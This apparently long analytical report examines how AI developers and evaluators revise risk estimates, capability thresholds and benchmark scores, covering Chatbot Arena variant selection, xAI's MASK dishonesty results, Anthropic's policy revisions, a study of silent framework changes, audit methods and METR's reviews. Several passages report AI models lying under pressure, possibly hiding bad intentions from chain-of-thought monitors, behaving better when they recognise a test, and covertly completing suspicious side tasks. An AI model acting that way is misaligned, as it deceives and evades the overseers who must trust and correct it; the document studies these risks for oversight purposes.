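Selection instead biases an estimate upward when a high score is the favourable result. On the website Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena, then Arena), people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns these votes into ratings, which developers use in their marketing.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Chatbot Arena let some developers test several private variants of a model and publish only their preferred variant's score. Between January and March 2025, they identified 27 private variants from Meta, all shortly before it released Llama 4, and ten from Google. They found another 16 from Meta on the site's leaderboard for image tasks. They also proved that the expected best score of two or more variants is higher than the expected score of a single submission, as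 long as the scores vary.

To test this on the real site, they submitted two identical copies of one of their own models. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the confidence intervals of the two identical copies overlap, so the difference is within the expected noise. That is true, but a developer exploits this noise when it picks the best of several scores. The intervals extended roughly 21 points either way. If they are 95% intervals, the standard error is about 11 points, and choosing the better of two identical copies adds about 6 points on average. Choosing the best of 27 would add a little over 20.

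The gain can be larger when the variants differ in quality, but how much larger is unclear. Singh and colleagues report in one place that testing ten variants in a simulation raised the best score by about 100 points, and in another that testing twenty raised it by about 50. They could not measure Meta's actual gain because they had no access to its private variants' scores. They disclosed that most of them worked at Cohere, a competing developer with its own models on the site.

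According to The Decoder, LMArena also defended private testing as a legitimate way to find out which variant people like best. If a developer tests ten variants and releases the one users prefer, part of the higher score does reflect a better product. The defence fails if the developer releases a different version. Meta's "experimental" version of Llama 4 Maverick ranked second on the site, but users noticed that the public version lacked the experimental one's expressive, emoji-filled style, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*.

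The site has since tightened its rules. LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (2025) introduced a public log of changes to its methods. Arena (2026) requires a developer that wants a score before release to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. Arena removes the model if the released version differs or if the public cannot use it within two weeks.

These rules address the problem with Llama 4 Maverick more than the wider problem of selection. A developer could test ten variants, release the best one and still comply with the rules. Singh and colleagues had asked the site to publish every score permanently and to limit the number of private variants, for example to three at a time. Publishing every score would let readers see how many variants a developer tested to get its best score.

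### xAI's results near its 50% limit

xAI has an explicit numerical limit on how often a model may lie in a test. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) makes a dishonesty rate below "1 out of 2" on a test called MASK a criterion for deploying a model. An earlier version from August 2025 contained the same limit, which the critical post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* quotes while arguing that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment.

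MASK consists of 1,000 questions. The tester pressures the model to lie, separately asks it what it believes, and compares the answers. The dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the model has a consistent belief and contradicts it. xAI reported a dishonesty rate of 43% for Grok 4 and the following rates for later models.

| Model and date | Test setting | Dishonesty rate |
|---|---|---|
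| Grok Code Fast 1, August 2025 | Without agent software | 71.9% |
| Grok 4 Fast, September 2025 | With reasoning | 47% |
| Grok 4 Fast, September 2025 | Without reasoning | 63% |
| Grok 4.1, November 2025 | Thinking | 49% |
| Grok 4.1, November 2025 | Non-Thinking | 46% |
| Grok 4.20, April 2026 | Single agent, modified MASK | 27% |

Grok 4.1 Thinking's 49% dishonesty rate (which Gallagher mislabels an honesty rate) looks suspicious because it is so close to the 50% limit. With 1,000 questions, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, if the questions are a random sample of those xAI might have asked. The true rate could easily be on either side of the limit. If it was 51%, a single test would still give a result below the limit about a quarter of the time. xAI might also have run the test several times and published the lowest result, but the figure would look the same.

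A rate of 49% is also unsurprising given the results for Grok 4 and for Grok 4 Fast with reasoning, which were 43% and 47%. Some results will fall just under a limit by coincidence, so a single one is almost no evidence of how the developer reached it. A cluster of results just below the limit, with few just above, would be better evidence, but detecting one would require many more results than xAI has published.

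xAI's other results make manipulation of this one less likely. It published and released two models with rates well above the limit, which suggests that the limit put little pressure on it to obtain a passing score. In xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), the company argued that a rate of 71.9% was not a serious concern because the model was for coding and few people would use it as a general assistant. The limit has no exception for coding models. Elsewhere in the same card, xAI acknowledged that people could use the model for general chat and gave this as its reason for running the evaluations. For Grok 4 Fast, it reported 63% without reasoning and still described the model as low risk overall, advising developers who needed truthful answers to turn reasoning on.

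xAI accepted the adverse result rather than revising it, and decided that it did not matter. This is a more serious problem than the 49%, and an outsider can see it without statistics.

The test's settings also affect the result far more than chance does. When xAI added a short instruction telling Grok 4 Fast to be truthful, the dishonesty rate fell from 47% to 21% with reasoning, and from 63% to 54% without. xAI said in one passage that it had implemented an honesty instruction in Grok 4 Fast, but in another that the deployed system prompt, the standing instructions it gives the model, did not include one, so it is unclear whether users would get the benefit. The framework's limit does not specify a reasoning mode, a system prompt or a number of runs, so a developer could often choose a setting that passes.

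Later results are hard to compare with the limit. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports 27% on a "modified version" of MASK and concludes that the model is significantly more honest than Grok 4. But the 43% it gives for Grok 4 is the same figure xAI had published from the original version, so the comparison may mix two tests. The card gives no result for the multi-agent mode because, xAI says, the test interferes with the instructions to each agent. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* lists a test called "MASK-Rectified". xAI published its *Model Card* (2026) for Grok 4.6 on 12 August and corrected the MASK result five days later. The changelog entry gives neither the old value nor the new one, so readers cannot tell from it whether the correction raised or lowered the result.

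## Changing the threshold or the risk rating

A developer can also clear a model by changing the capability threshold, without retesting the model or revising the estimate. Suppose a developer believes that a model would significantly help a team of experts build a weapon. The model has crossed the threshold if the threshold is significant help, but not if the developer redefines it as the ability to replace the experts. Risk ratings can also hide an increase in risk, because a category such as "very low" has no stated upper limit and may still seem to fit.

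Anthropic changed its capability thresholds four times between February and July 2026.

| Version and date | Earlier threshold | New threshold | Nearest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0, 24 February | Automate the work of an entry-level researcher | Compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one | Weeks after Claude Opus 4.6 |
| 3.1, 2 April | Compress two years of progress into one | Replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers, or double the rate of progress expected without AI's help | Days before Claude Mythos Preview |
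| 3.3, 26 May | Significantly help threat actors make weapons far more damaging than COVID-19 | Substitute for the scarce experts needed to make weapons at least as damaging as COVID-19 | Shortly before Claude Opus 4.8 and two weeks before Claude Mythos 5 |
| 3.4, 8 July | Double the rate of progress expected without AI's help | Double both that rate and the fastest sustained rate seen before AI helped much | A month after Claude Mythos 5 and shortly before Claude Opus 5 |

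### The end of AI R&D-4

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote on its policy page that the AI R&D-4 threshold was becoming harder to rule out. Two weeks later, it published *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which no longer contained that threshold.

Two new thresholds cover the same ground. One concerns AI that could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams, which is far more than replacing one junior researcher. The other concerns AI that people rely on heavily, that has access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly commit sabotage with catastrophic consequences. In the June system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic called this second threshold "similar in spirit" to AI R&D-4 and said that several past models would probably meet it. The comparison is reasonable because AI R&D-4 mainly required a written argument about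 misalignment. Anthropic thus replaced a misalignment rule-out it could barely defend with a threshold it accepts its models have crossed, and it made the threshold for automated research much harder to reach.

Version 3.0 also changed what Anthropic must do when a model reaches a threshold. In version 2.2, Anthropic had publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. In version 3.0, it separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry and said it could not commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. According to GovAI, Anthropic still promises at least ASL-3 protections at both of its chemical and biological thresholds, but at the automated research threshold it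 promises only to pursue the relevant goals in its safety roadmap.

It is unclear whether a current model would have met AI R&D-4. In June, Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos 5 did not seem close to substituting for its researchers and engineers, "especially relatively senior ones". That leaves more doubt about junior ones, and by August substantial numbers of the company's engineers thought AI might soon replace junior colleagues. Ruling out AI R&D-4 under the old wording would probably have been even harder to defend than it was for Claude Opus 4.6.

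### Defining a doubling of progress

Anthropic said it wrote version 3.1 because readers had found an ambiguity. Compressing two years of progress into one could mean doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve, or doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic chose the first meaning. The two differ because doubling research work does not necessarily double progress. In the policy's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain.

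The choice mattered because the median respondent to the February staff survey thought that Claude Opus 4.6 had raised their productivity by 100%. If that estimate were accurate, the model would be at about the threshold on the productivity reading. There are good reasons to distrust the estimate, including METR's doubts about such self-reports, and the phrase "AI progress" fits Anthropic's reading better. But the clarification removed the reading on which the company was closest to the threshold.

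Version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* also added a second way to cross the threshold, which is for models to substitute for all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five. Anthropic described the revision as mostly clarification, but acknowledged in its changelog that the new definition included some substantive changes.

The July revision addressed a narrower problem. Suppose AI progress once ran at 10 points a year on some index, would now have slowed to 7 without help from AI, and is actually running at 15. This meets version 3.1's condition on speed, because progress is more than twice what it would be without AI. Version 3.4 also requires progress to reach 20, twice the old record. Anthropic reasoned that if AI is only making up for a slowdown elsewhere, progress may well continue at a steady pace, whereas the threshold is meant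 to mark the onset of dramatic self-improvement. The revision also replaced a requirement that the trend "could lead" to even greater acceleration with a requirement that this "seems likely".

Both edits make the threshold harder to meet. The first is better for outsiders in one respect, because they can at least try to measure the fastest past rate of progress, while nobody can observe how fast AI would be improving without AI.

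Anthropic's published statements suggest that no model had met the version 3.1 definition when Anthropic changed it. In June the company reported no sustained doubling of progress attributable to AI, and in August it still judged that the pace had not doubled. The definition matters because a model that crosses this threshold can trigger external review. If a model crosses it and Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, Anthropic must delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

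### From helping experts to replacing them

The change to the novel-weapons threshold, which Anthropic calls CB-2, probably affected a real model. Until May, it covered AI that could "significantly help threat actors", such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing. It now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for the scarce experts whose absence is the main barrier to developing new weapons. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs from top universities. To cross the threshold, a model must let that team do all the work, from design to deployment, that would otherwise require recruiting one of a few hundred world-leading specialists.

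Anthropic wrote in the policy's changelog that it had revised the threshold to track the threat better. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.8 shows the old and new wording side by side. There, Anthropic called the change a clarification and said that its past arguments that a model had not crossed the old threshold would also work for the new one. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi objected that the new threshold is strictly harder to pass and that "revision" was the accurate word. He also disputed the assumption that world-leading expertise is the only bottleneck that matters.

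Thezvi's word "strictly" is slightly too strong, because one part of the threshold became easier to meet. The old threshold applied only to weapons far more damaging than COVID-19, while the new one includes weapons that would do comparable damage. But thezvi is right that the capability requirement became harder to meet, since a model can help a team a great deal without replacing a specialist the team lacks.

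Anthropic's assurance about its past arguments is also less informative than it sounds. If the new threshold demands more of a model, most arguments that a model fell short of the old one will automatically apply to the new one. Readers need to know whether a model that falls short of the new threshold would also have fallen short of the old one. The Opus 4.8 card gives some reason to doubt this, because Anthropic said it was uncertain how much the model might speed up weapons development by people who already had the expertise. That uncertainty is directly relevant to whether the model significantly helps expert-backed teams, but has little to do with whether it can replace an expert.

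On 9 June, two weeks after the change, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5. In the system card, Anthropic judged that the model could significantly help well-resourced threat actors, and that it would likely speed up expert teams' work on novel biological weapons and "materially" increase their chances of success. Anthropic still concluded that Mythos 5 fell short of "the specific threshold in version 3.3", but it placed the model near that threshold and called the judgement much less clear than for earlier models.

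The strongest evidence for crossing the threshold came from a defensive exercise. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a way to protect crops from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease. Two of the three non-specialist teams outperformed all three specialist teams, and expert graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. With only six teams, luck or the skill of individual participants could explain much of the result.

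Other results suggested that Mythos 5 was less capable. In a trial involving catastrophic scenarios, none of the five teams produced a plan without critical gaps. Reviewers found the model weak at coming up with original ideas and at recovering when they pointed out its mistakes. Anthropic concluded that the model might be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas but not in most.

Under the old wording, Mythos 5 would probably have met the requirement that a model provide significant help. It is harder to tell from the published results whether it could have helped with weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. Anthropic took the same position in its August risk report. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic accepted that its models might significantly help such actors but still placed them below the new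 threshold. In September, Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 was also below the threshold.

Ruling out the threshold had little practical effect on safeguards. At this threshold, Anthropic's policy promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3 across a wider range of uses, and Anthropic added much of that anyway. It released the public version of the model, Claude Fable 5, with new classifiers (automatic filters) that restrict advanced biology research, and planned to give only vetted users access to those abilities in Mythos 5. But the rule-out did spare Anthropic an awkward comparison between its security and its own policy, which recommends that developers protect models over this threshold well enough that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to steal them. Anthropic's risk reports must discuss, where relevant, whether it meets that standard. In the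 Mythos 5 card, Anthropic admitted that a highly sophisticated state could have a significant chance of accessing the model's unguarded biological capabilities if it made a determined attempt.

### When a developer should change a threshold

Developers choose thresholds before they know what a dangerous model will look like, so some of their first choices will be wrong. In 2024, for example, Anthropic stopped treating a model's ability to replicate autonomously as an automatic trigger for stricter safeguards, because it decided that the level it had originally set did not justify them. In the same revision it added a threshold for automated AI research, and in 2025 it added one for helping state weapons programmes. A ban on changing thresholds would have prevented these additions as well as the correction.

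Reasonable arguments also support the new weapons threshold. The old wording, "significantly help", is so vague that a good reference library might qualify. Testers can get closer to measuring substitution by comparing non-specialists who have the model with specialists, as Anthropic's crop exercise tried to do. It is also better to settle ambiguous wording before a borderline model arrives, when the developer has less at stake.

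Anthropic settled this wording two weeks before it released a borderline model. Since it tests models during training, it may already have had some results for Mythos 5. The dates alone don't show that those results influenced the change. To judge that, an outsider would need to know when someone first proposed the new text and what the company knew about the model by then. As a simpler safeguard, Anthropic could have judged the next frontier model against both versions, which would have shown readers whether the change affected the outcome. This would have taken little extra work because Anthropic had already collected the evidence.

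### How much of a revision developers disclose

Outsiders can follow most of these changes because Anthropic publishes redlines, marked-up copies that show every edit, though it did not publish one for version 3.0. Most developers provide less. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured how much of each revision a reader could learn from the developer's account of it.

Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected the public versions of the safety frameworks from all twelve developers that have released one since the AI Seoul Summit of 2024, along with the frameworks' changelogs, redlines and announcements. The collection includes 43 framework files and nine companion documents. Nine of the files are replacements that a developer uploaded under an existing version label. Two of these made material changes, so two readers could have different policies with the same version label.

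Seven developers had published at least two labelled versions. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions in 710 rows of data, each covering one commitment. For each row, Zhu coded whether the developer kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or added the commitment, or moved it to another document or a non-binding section. A change is material if it affects the commitment's scope, its trigger, who must act, how strong the obligation is, what the developer will disclose, or what follows from a result.

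For each material change, the study then asks what someone would learn from the developer's account alone. The change is announced if the reader would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. It is partially announced if the account mentions the commitment, or the general class it belongs to, without giving the substance or direction of the change. Otherwise it is silent. If *M* is the number of material changes, *P* the number partially announced and *S* the number silent, then:

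strict silent revision rate = (*S* + *P*) / *M*

lenient silent revision rate = *S* / *M*

Anthropic made 86 material changes in its move to version 3.0. It announced 28, partially announced 31 and did not announce 27. The strict rate, which counts partially announced changes as unannounced, is therefore 58/86, or 67%. The lenient rate, which counts only the fully unannounced changes, is 27/86, or 31%. One of those 27 changes removed a commitment to maintain a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

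| Revision | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate | Weakened, removed or moved, as a share of changes to existing commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% | 82% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% | 93% |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% | 94% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% | 71% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% | 38% |
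| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% | 46% |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 version | 21 | 86% | 62% | 69% |
| Naver 2024 version to 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 25% | 73% |

Across these eight revisions, 64% of material changes were silent on the strict reading and 30% on the lenient one. These rates exclude the other four revisions, all from xAI, because it published no account of its changes. Across all twelve revisions, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings.

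Revisions often removed numbers from thresholds. Google DeepMind's threshold for automated research had referred to substantially accelerating progress from 2020–2024 rates, and gave doubling as an example. The next version dropped the example and referred only to "historical rates", while the company's announcement said it had "sharpened" its capability levels. Without the example, DeepMind has more freedom to decide what counts as substantial.

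Longer accounts did not reliably disclose more, and neither did itemised changelogs compared with narrative announcements. The strict rate was 61% for changelogs and 70% for narrative announcements, a difference that could easily be chance with eight revisions. Accounts that listed more separate items tended to leave less out, though the sample is too small to measure that relationship well. Zhu also examined the redline of Anthropic's change from version 3.0 to 3.1, which showed all five material changes. A reader who relied on Anthropic's written summaries would have missed two of them on the strict reading.

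The 64% figure is less certain than the 30% figure because it depends on the line between announced and partially announced changes. Zhu wrote the codebook and settled the disputed cases, while language models did the first coding and all the reliability checks. On a sample of fifty cases, two other models agreed only weakly with Zhu's codes for how fully developers had announced changes. They scored 0.59 and 0.60, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.667 is the usual minimum even for tentative conclusions. Their own codes produced strict rates a few points lower. All the coders were Claude models, and Anthropic's two revisions supply 42% of the material changes in the eight-revision sample. The results are not favorable to Anthropic, but models from another developer, or preferably human coders, would have been a more independent check.

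Developers disclosed weakenings less often than strengthenings in seven of the eight revisions. If direction made no difference and ties never occurred, at least seven would show this pattern by chance about 3.5% of the time. This is moderate evidence, and some of the comparisons rest on few changes. OpenAI's revision, for example, contained only two strengthenings.

Zhu does not infer intent, and suggests that changelog writers may simply be enthusiastic about the new measures they introduced. The study covers frameworks, so it cannot show how often developers revise their estimates of particular models. A low silent revision rate also does not mean that a developer described a change fairly. For example, Anthropic's change to the weapons threshold was fully visible in the redline, and the dispute was over whether to call it a clarification.

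### Ratings that developers raised

Some revisions in 2026 went against the developer's immediate interests. In its August risk report, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

In April, Anthropic called the risk from Claude Mythos Preview "very low" but higher than for previous models, and in June it used nearly the same words for Claude Mythos 5. In July, it still rated the alignment risk from Claude Opus 5 as "very low". So the risk had grown within the same category, and a reader who compared only the labels would have seen no change until August.

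The Next Web reported that Anthropic attributed the August increase to recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic thought its own arguments "likely still support" the lower rating, but chose the higher one to reflect uncertainty. Senior people at the company argued on both sides. The increase suggests that Anthropic does not always revise ratings in its own favour, but it placed relatively little burden on the company, because the policy attaches no additional safeguard to a move from "very low" to "low".

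Anthropic also corrected an earlier rating for known chemical and biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, its classifiers had not run on traffic through the platforms it used to collect human feedback. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. An internal setting had turned off both the filters and the logging, so the company used a model to search the raw transcripts. Staff then read the 62 high-risk transcripts that came from neither its own teams nor deliberate safety testing, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

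Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the gap had increased the real-world risk, but said the discovery made it more likely that other unknown problems existed. It therefore raised its February rating from "very low" to "low". This is a good example of honest correction, because the company disclosed an error that outsiders would have struggled to find and revised a conclusion it had already used. But it also shows that the original rating relied on safeguards Anthropic had not fully checked.

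The security commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) counts these as the only two of four ratings that rose. It describes the rating for automated research as staying at "low", though with less conviction. But METR recorded the February rating for that risk as "very low", so that rating seems to have risen too. Outside reviewers also examined the August report.

OpenAI made an adverse revision with larger consequences. On 7 August 2026, according to Reuters, it said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, and it paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, OpenAI named Astra as its first model at that level. It could have kept describing the result as uncertain, but the firmer conclusion meant that its framework required safeguards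 during development. OpenAI still began releasing Astra to selected customers on 3 September, with access to its full cyber capabilities limited to a small group of testers.

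## Tracing an estimate's revisions in an audit

Outsiders know about most of the revisions described so far only because a developer disclosed them. An auditor with access to a company's internal records can look for undisclosed revisions by reconstructing the revision record, the dated series of first answers, drafts, reruns and changes that led to a published estimate. AI auditors have no standard procedure for this, so the one below draws on the methods of financial auditors and the first outside reviews of AI risk reports.

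| Step | What it can reveal | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List every estimate that fed the decision | Results the developer obtained but left out | The developer writes the list and may omit some |
| 2. Obtain the first answers, raw logs, drafts and internal critiques | What the estimate was before anyone changed it | Staff overwrote the first version, or the developer supplies only a summary |
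| 3. Date each change and identify who asked for it and why | Changes that followed an alarming result or came just before a release | People made the request in conversation, or wrote down the reason afterwards |
| 4. Check whether favourable results received the same scrutiny | One-sided checks | Nobody recorded the checks that found nothing |
| 5. Recompute the conclusion from the first data | Whether the revisions changed the decision | The developer set no pass mark, or the first data no longer exist |
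| 6. Interview the people whose answers changed | Whether they had misread the question, reconsidered or felt pressure | The developer picks the interviewees, or their memories have faded |

A developer that ran five tests and reported one may include only that one in its list of tests. But tests use computing time, so the auditor can compare the list with the developer's usage logs and ask about any missing runs. Opinions are harder to trace. If a manager asked three specialists whether a model was safe and wrote down one reply, only the people involved would know about the other two.

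When a developer supplies summaries instead of first versions, as Anthropic did with its follow-up conversations, the auditor depends on whoever wrote the summaries. If the first version no longer exists, the auditor should report the gap and not assume the first version matched the final one. Financial auditors who cannot get enough evidence must qualify their opinion or decline to give one.

To check for equal scrutiny, the auditor needs to know how many adverse and favourable results the developer checked, and how many of each it changed. In its Claude Opus 4.6 survey of sixteen people, Anthropic followed up with exactly the five who had given adverse answers. The chance of picking those five at random would have been one in 4,368. So the choice was not random, but Anthropic might still have had a good reason for it. A fairer test would compare people whose answers were equally inconsistent,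 and the auditor would need all sixteen completed forms to do this.

The auditor can also check favourable results that the developer did not revise. Suppose the developer scored 1,000 attempts at a dangerous task as failures, and the auditor rereads 60 of them, chosen at random. If all 60 were failures, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of the 1,000 were scored wrongly. The developer could still have missed almost 50 successes, which would matter a great deal if the official count of successes was ten.

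When recomputing the conclusion, the auditor should reverse the revisions together as well as one at a time. Suppose a model first scored 53% on a test with a threshold of 50%, and three corrections each lowered the score by two points, leaving 47%. Reversing any one of them gives 49%, which is still below the threshold, so no single correction appears to have changed the outcome. Reversing all three brings the score back to 53%, above the threshold. All three corrections may be right, but the auditor should examine them most closely because together they changed the outcome.

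Interviews work best if nobody from management is present and the auditor asks people what they originally believed before showing them the record. It also helps to interview some people whose answers did not change, because a few may have doubted a reassuring answer that nobody asked them to reconsider.

### How financial auditors test estimates

Company accounts contain many estimates, such as how many borrowers will default or how much a lawsuit will cost, and managers often stand to gain from a particular figure. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board sets out how to audit these estimates in its standard ISA 540 (Revised). The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of US-listed companies, does so in AS 2501.

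Under both standards, auditors can use any of three approaches or combine them. They can test how management made the estimate by examining its method, data and assumptions. They can form an independent estimate, either a single figure or a range, and compare it with management's. Or they can check the estimate against later events. If a company valued its unsold stock at $10 million on 31 December and sold it all for $6 million in January, the sale is probably better evidence of the stock's value than the company's valuation model.

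Reconstructing an estimate's revision history belongs to the first approach. Reviewers of AI systems have also used later events. METR, for example, considered Claude Opus 4.6's record in public use.

Under ISA 540, auditors must also review how earlier estimates turned out. US auditors have a similar duty under AS 2401, a separate standard on fraud. Auditors look for patterns and, under ISA 540, should not second-guess judgements that were reasonable at the time. An unbiased forecaster's estimates should be too low about as often as too high, so six independent estimates would all turn out too low only about once in 64 times.

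An auditor could look back at Anthropic's February survey in the same way. The three months it asked about ended in May, so the auditor could ask the same sixteen people how close the model had come by then to replacing a colleague, given the tools that others had built around it. Their replies would help show whether the first answers or the revised ones were more accurate.

The rules on management bias come closest to addressing selective revision. ISA 540 requires auditors to consider whether management's judgements suggest bias, even if each one is reasonable on its own. Another US standard, AS 2810, gives the example of a company that corrects errors when doing so raises its reported earnings but not when it would lower them. An auditor can raise such a pattern without proving intent, but it is fraud only if managers meant to mislead. ISA 540 also bars auditors from favouring evidence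 that supports management's figure over evidence that contradicts it.

### JPMorgan's change of risk model

The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations documented a well-known case in *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013). In January 2012, the Chief Investment Office's trades in credit derivatives pushed both the office and the whole bank over their limits on value-at-risk, an estimate of the daily loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely. The bank temporarily raised its overall limit of $125 million. At the end of the month, the office switched to a new risk model that cut its measured risk by about half and ended the breach, and its traders then took on more risk.

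Analysts had concluded that the old model was too conservative, which would have been a legitimate reason to replace it. But the bank later found that the new model required staff to enter data into spreadsheets by hand, and that its formulas contained errors. One formula divided by the sum of two numbers when the modeller had meant to use their average. In May the bank went back to the old model and restated the office's average value-at-risk for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million. The trades eventually lost at least $6.2 billion.

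An auditor tracing the revisions would have noticed that the new model was introduced during a breach and came from the office responsible for that breach. Running both models on the same trades would have shown that the breach ended because the model changed, not because risk fell. The Senate investigators criticised the bank's regulator for failing to question a new model that lowered measured risk so sharply. The change called for a closer look even without proof that the analysts were insincere.

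The comparison with AI is limited because estimates of catastrophic risk can hardly be checked against outcomes. A bank can compare its model with its actual profits and losses every trading day, so it should be clear fairly soon if the model understates risk by half. Ten years without a catastrophe would be expected if the risk were 0.1% a year, but would also happen 74% of the time if it were 3%. Capability estimates are easier to check, because many people can try the model after its release.

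Financial auditors also have agreed accounting rules to audit against. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. No one has settled how to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, either. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, worries that talk of "auditing" is premature.

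That is a strong objection to an auditor certifying that a risk is "very low". It applies less to an audit of revisions, because an auditor can detect one-sided checking without knowing the true level of risk.

### What METR could check in its early reviews

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) included several of these steps. Anthropic had argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low. It gave METR an unredacted draft of its report, a draft critique by its Alignment Stress Testing team, and the evidence it had used to rule out that Opus 4 had reached the ASL-4 autonomy threshold.

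METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm or deny. Some concerned the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Developers monitor this text for signs of bad intentions, but a model may learn to leave them out if training penalises them. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR later said its questions had helped the company notice internal miscommunications.

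In that case METR followed up on a reassuring answer, and the correction made the evidence look worse. The first answer seems to have been an honest mistake, so auditors have good reason to question favourable answers even from companies they trust.

METR wanted to test the checklist further by interviewing employees who had not seen the company's answers. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers and let METR contact them and other staff privately. METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but one interview provides very little evidence.

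METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's figures for effective compute, which estimate how much computation a model's training would have needed with a fixed set of algorithms. The figures mattered because part of Anthropic's argument was that Opus 4 was only a moderate step up from earlier models and so was less likely to have surprising abilities. METR had to take many other claims on trust, and it acknowledged when it published the review that its practices would not be robust against a developer trying to game the process.

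METR agreed that the risk was very low, but thought Anthropic was too confident that it would notice misaligned reasoning. METR argued that a model could pursue a bad goal almost by instinct, without writing it down. It might also recognise that it was in a test and behave better there. Anthropic had also not explained how it judged the difficulty of sabotaging safety research or poisoning training data. Current models might be able to do either if the company took no precautions.

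Anthropic revised its report during the review. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor issues and six significant ones, and the published version lists nine minor and three significant. These totals understate how much changed, because some of the issues in the published version were new. Letting a developer respond before publication improves the report, but readers of the final version cannot see which arguments were weak at first.

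METR dealt with this in its next review, of Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, by publishing two documents. One covers the version METR received on 11 February 2026, and the other the revised version of 3 March. METR (2026) advised readers to use its review of the original.

Comparing the two shows that Anthropic improved its argument without changing the model. In its review of the February version, METR (2026) only "mostly" agreed that a model trained by Anthropic's current methods was unlikely to have dangerous goals. Anthropic had argued mainly from reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, and METR thought such goals could also arise at other stages. After the revision, METR dropped this objection and agreed with the claim. In total, it removed two significant issues and six minor ones.

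Anthropic did not fix everything METR had raised. Both versions of its report gave the staff survey result as zero out of sixteen and omitted the original split. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) repeated the first review's objection that this somewhat overstated the result. METR rated the issue as minor, but readers needed the original split more than any other part of the revision record.

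Anthropic also told METR privately that it had found problems with an experiment on how well the model could carry out a suspicious side task without attracting attention. The model had probably performed worse than reported, so the correction made an adverse result look less serious. METR became slightly less worried about that ability but, sensibly, slightly more inclined to expect uncaught mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments. An auditor could also look for the same kinds of problems in experiments with reassuring results.

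METR got a better answer about missing data from an automated scan that Anthropic had used to look for training tasks that rewarded a model for seeking power. Anthropic disclosed to METR that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks. If the failures were concentrated among the worst tasks, omitting those tasks would have made the training look safer. Anthropic staff did a basic check that the unscanned tasks did not seem more worrying than the rest, which substantially reduced METR's uncertainty.

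Because METR published two versions, readers can also see its own revisions. In the first, METR wrote that the changes in scale and training since the previous model were "significant enough" to weaken an argument from similarity. In the second, it called them "plausibly significant enough". METR said it had reworded one minor issue about these changes during Anthropic's publication review to reveal less of what the company had told it, which may explain the difference. It said nothing redacted was important to its major conclusions.

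### The reviews of the August 2026 risk report

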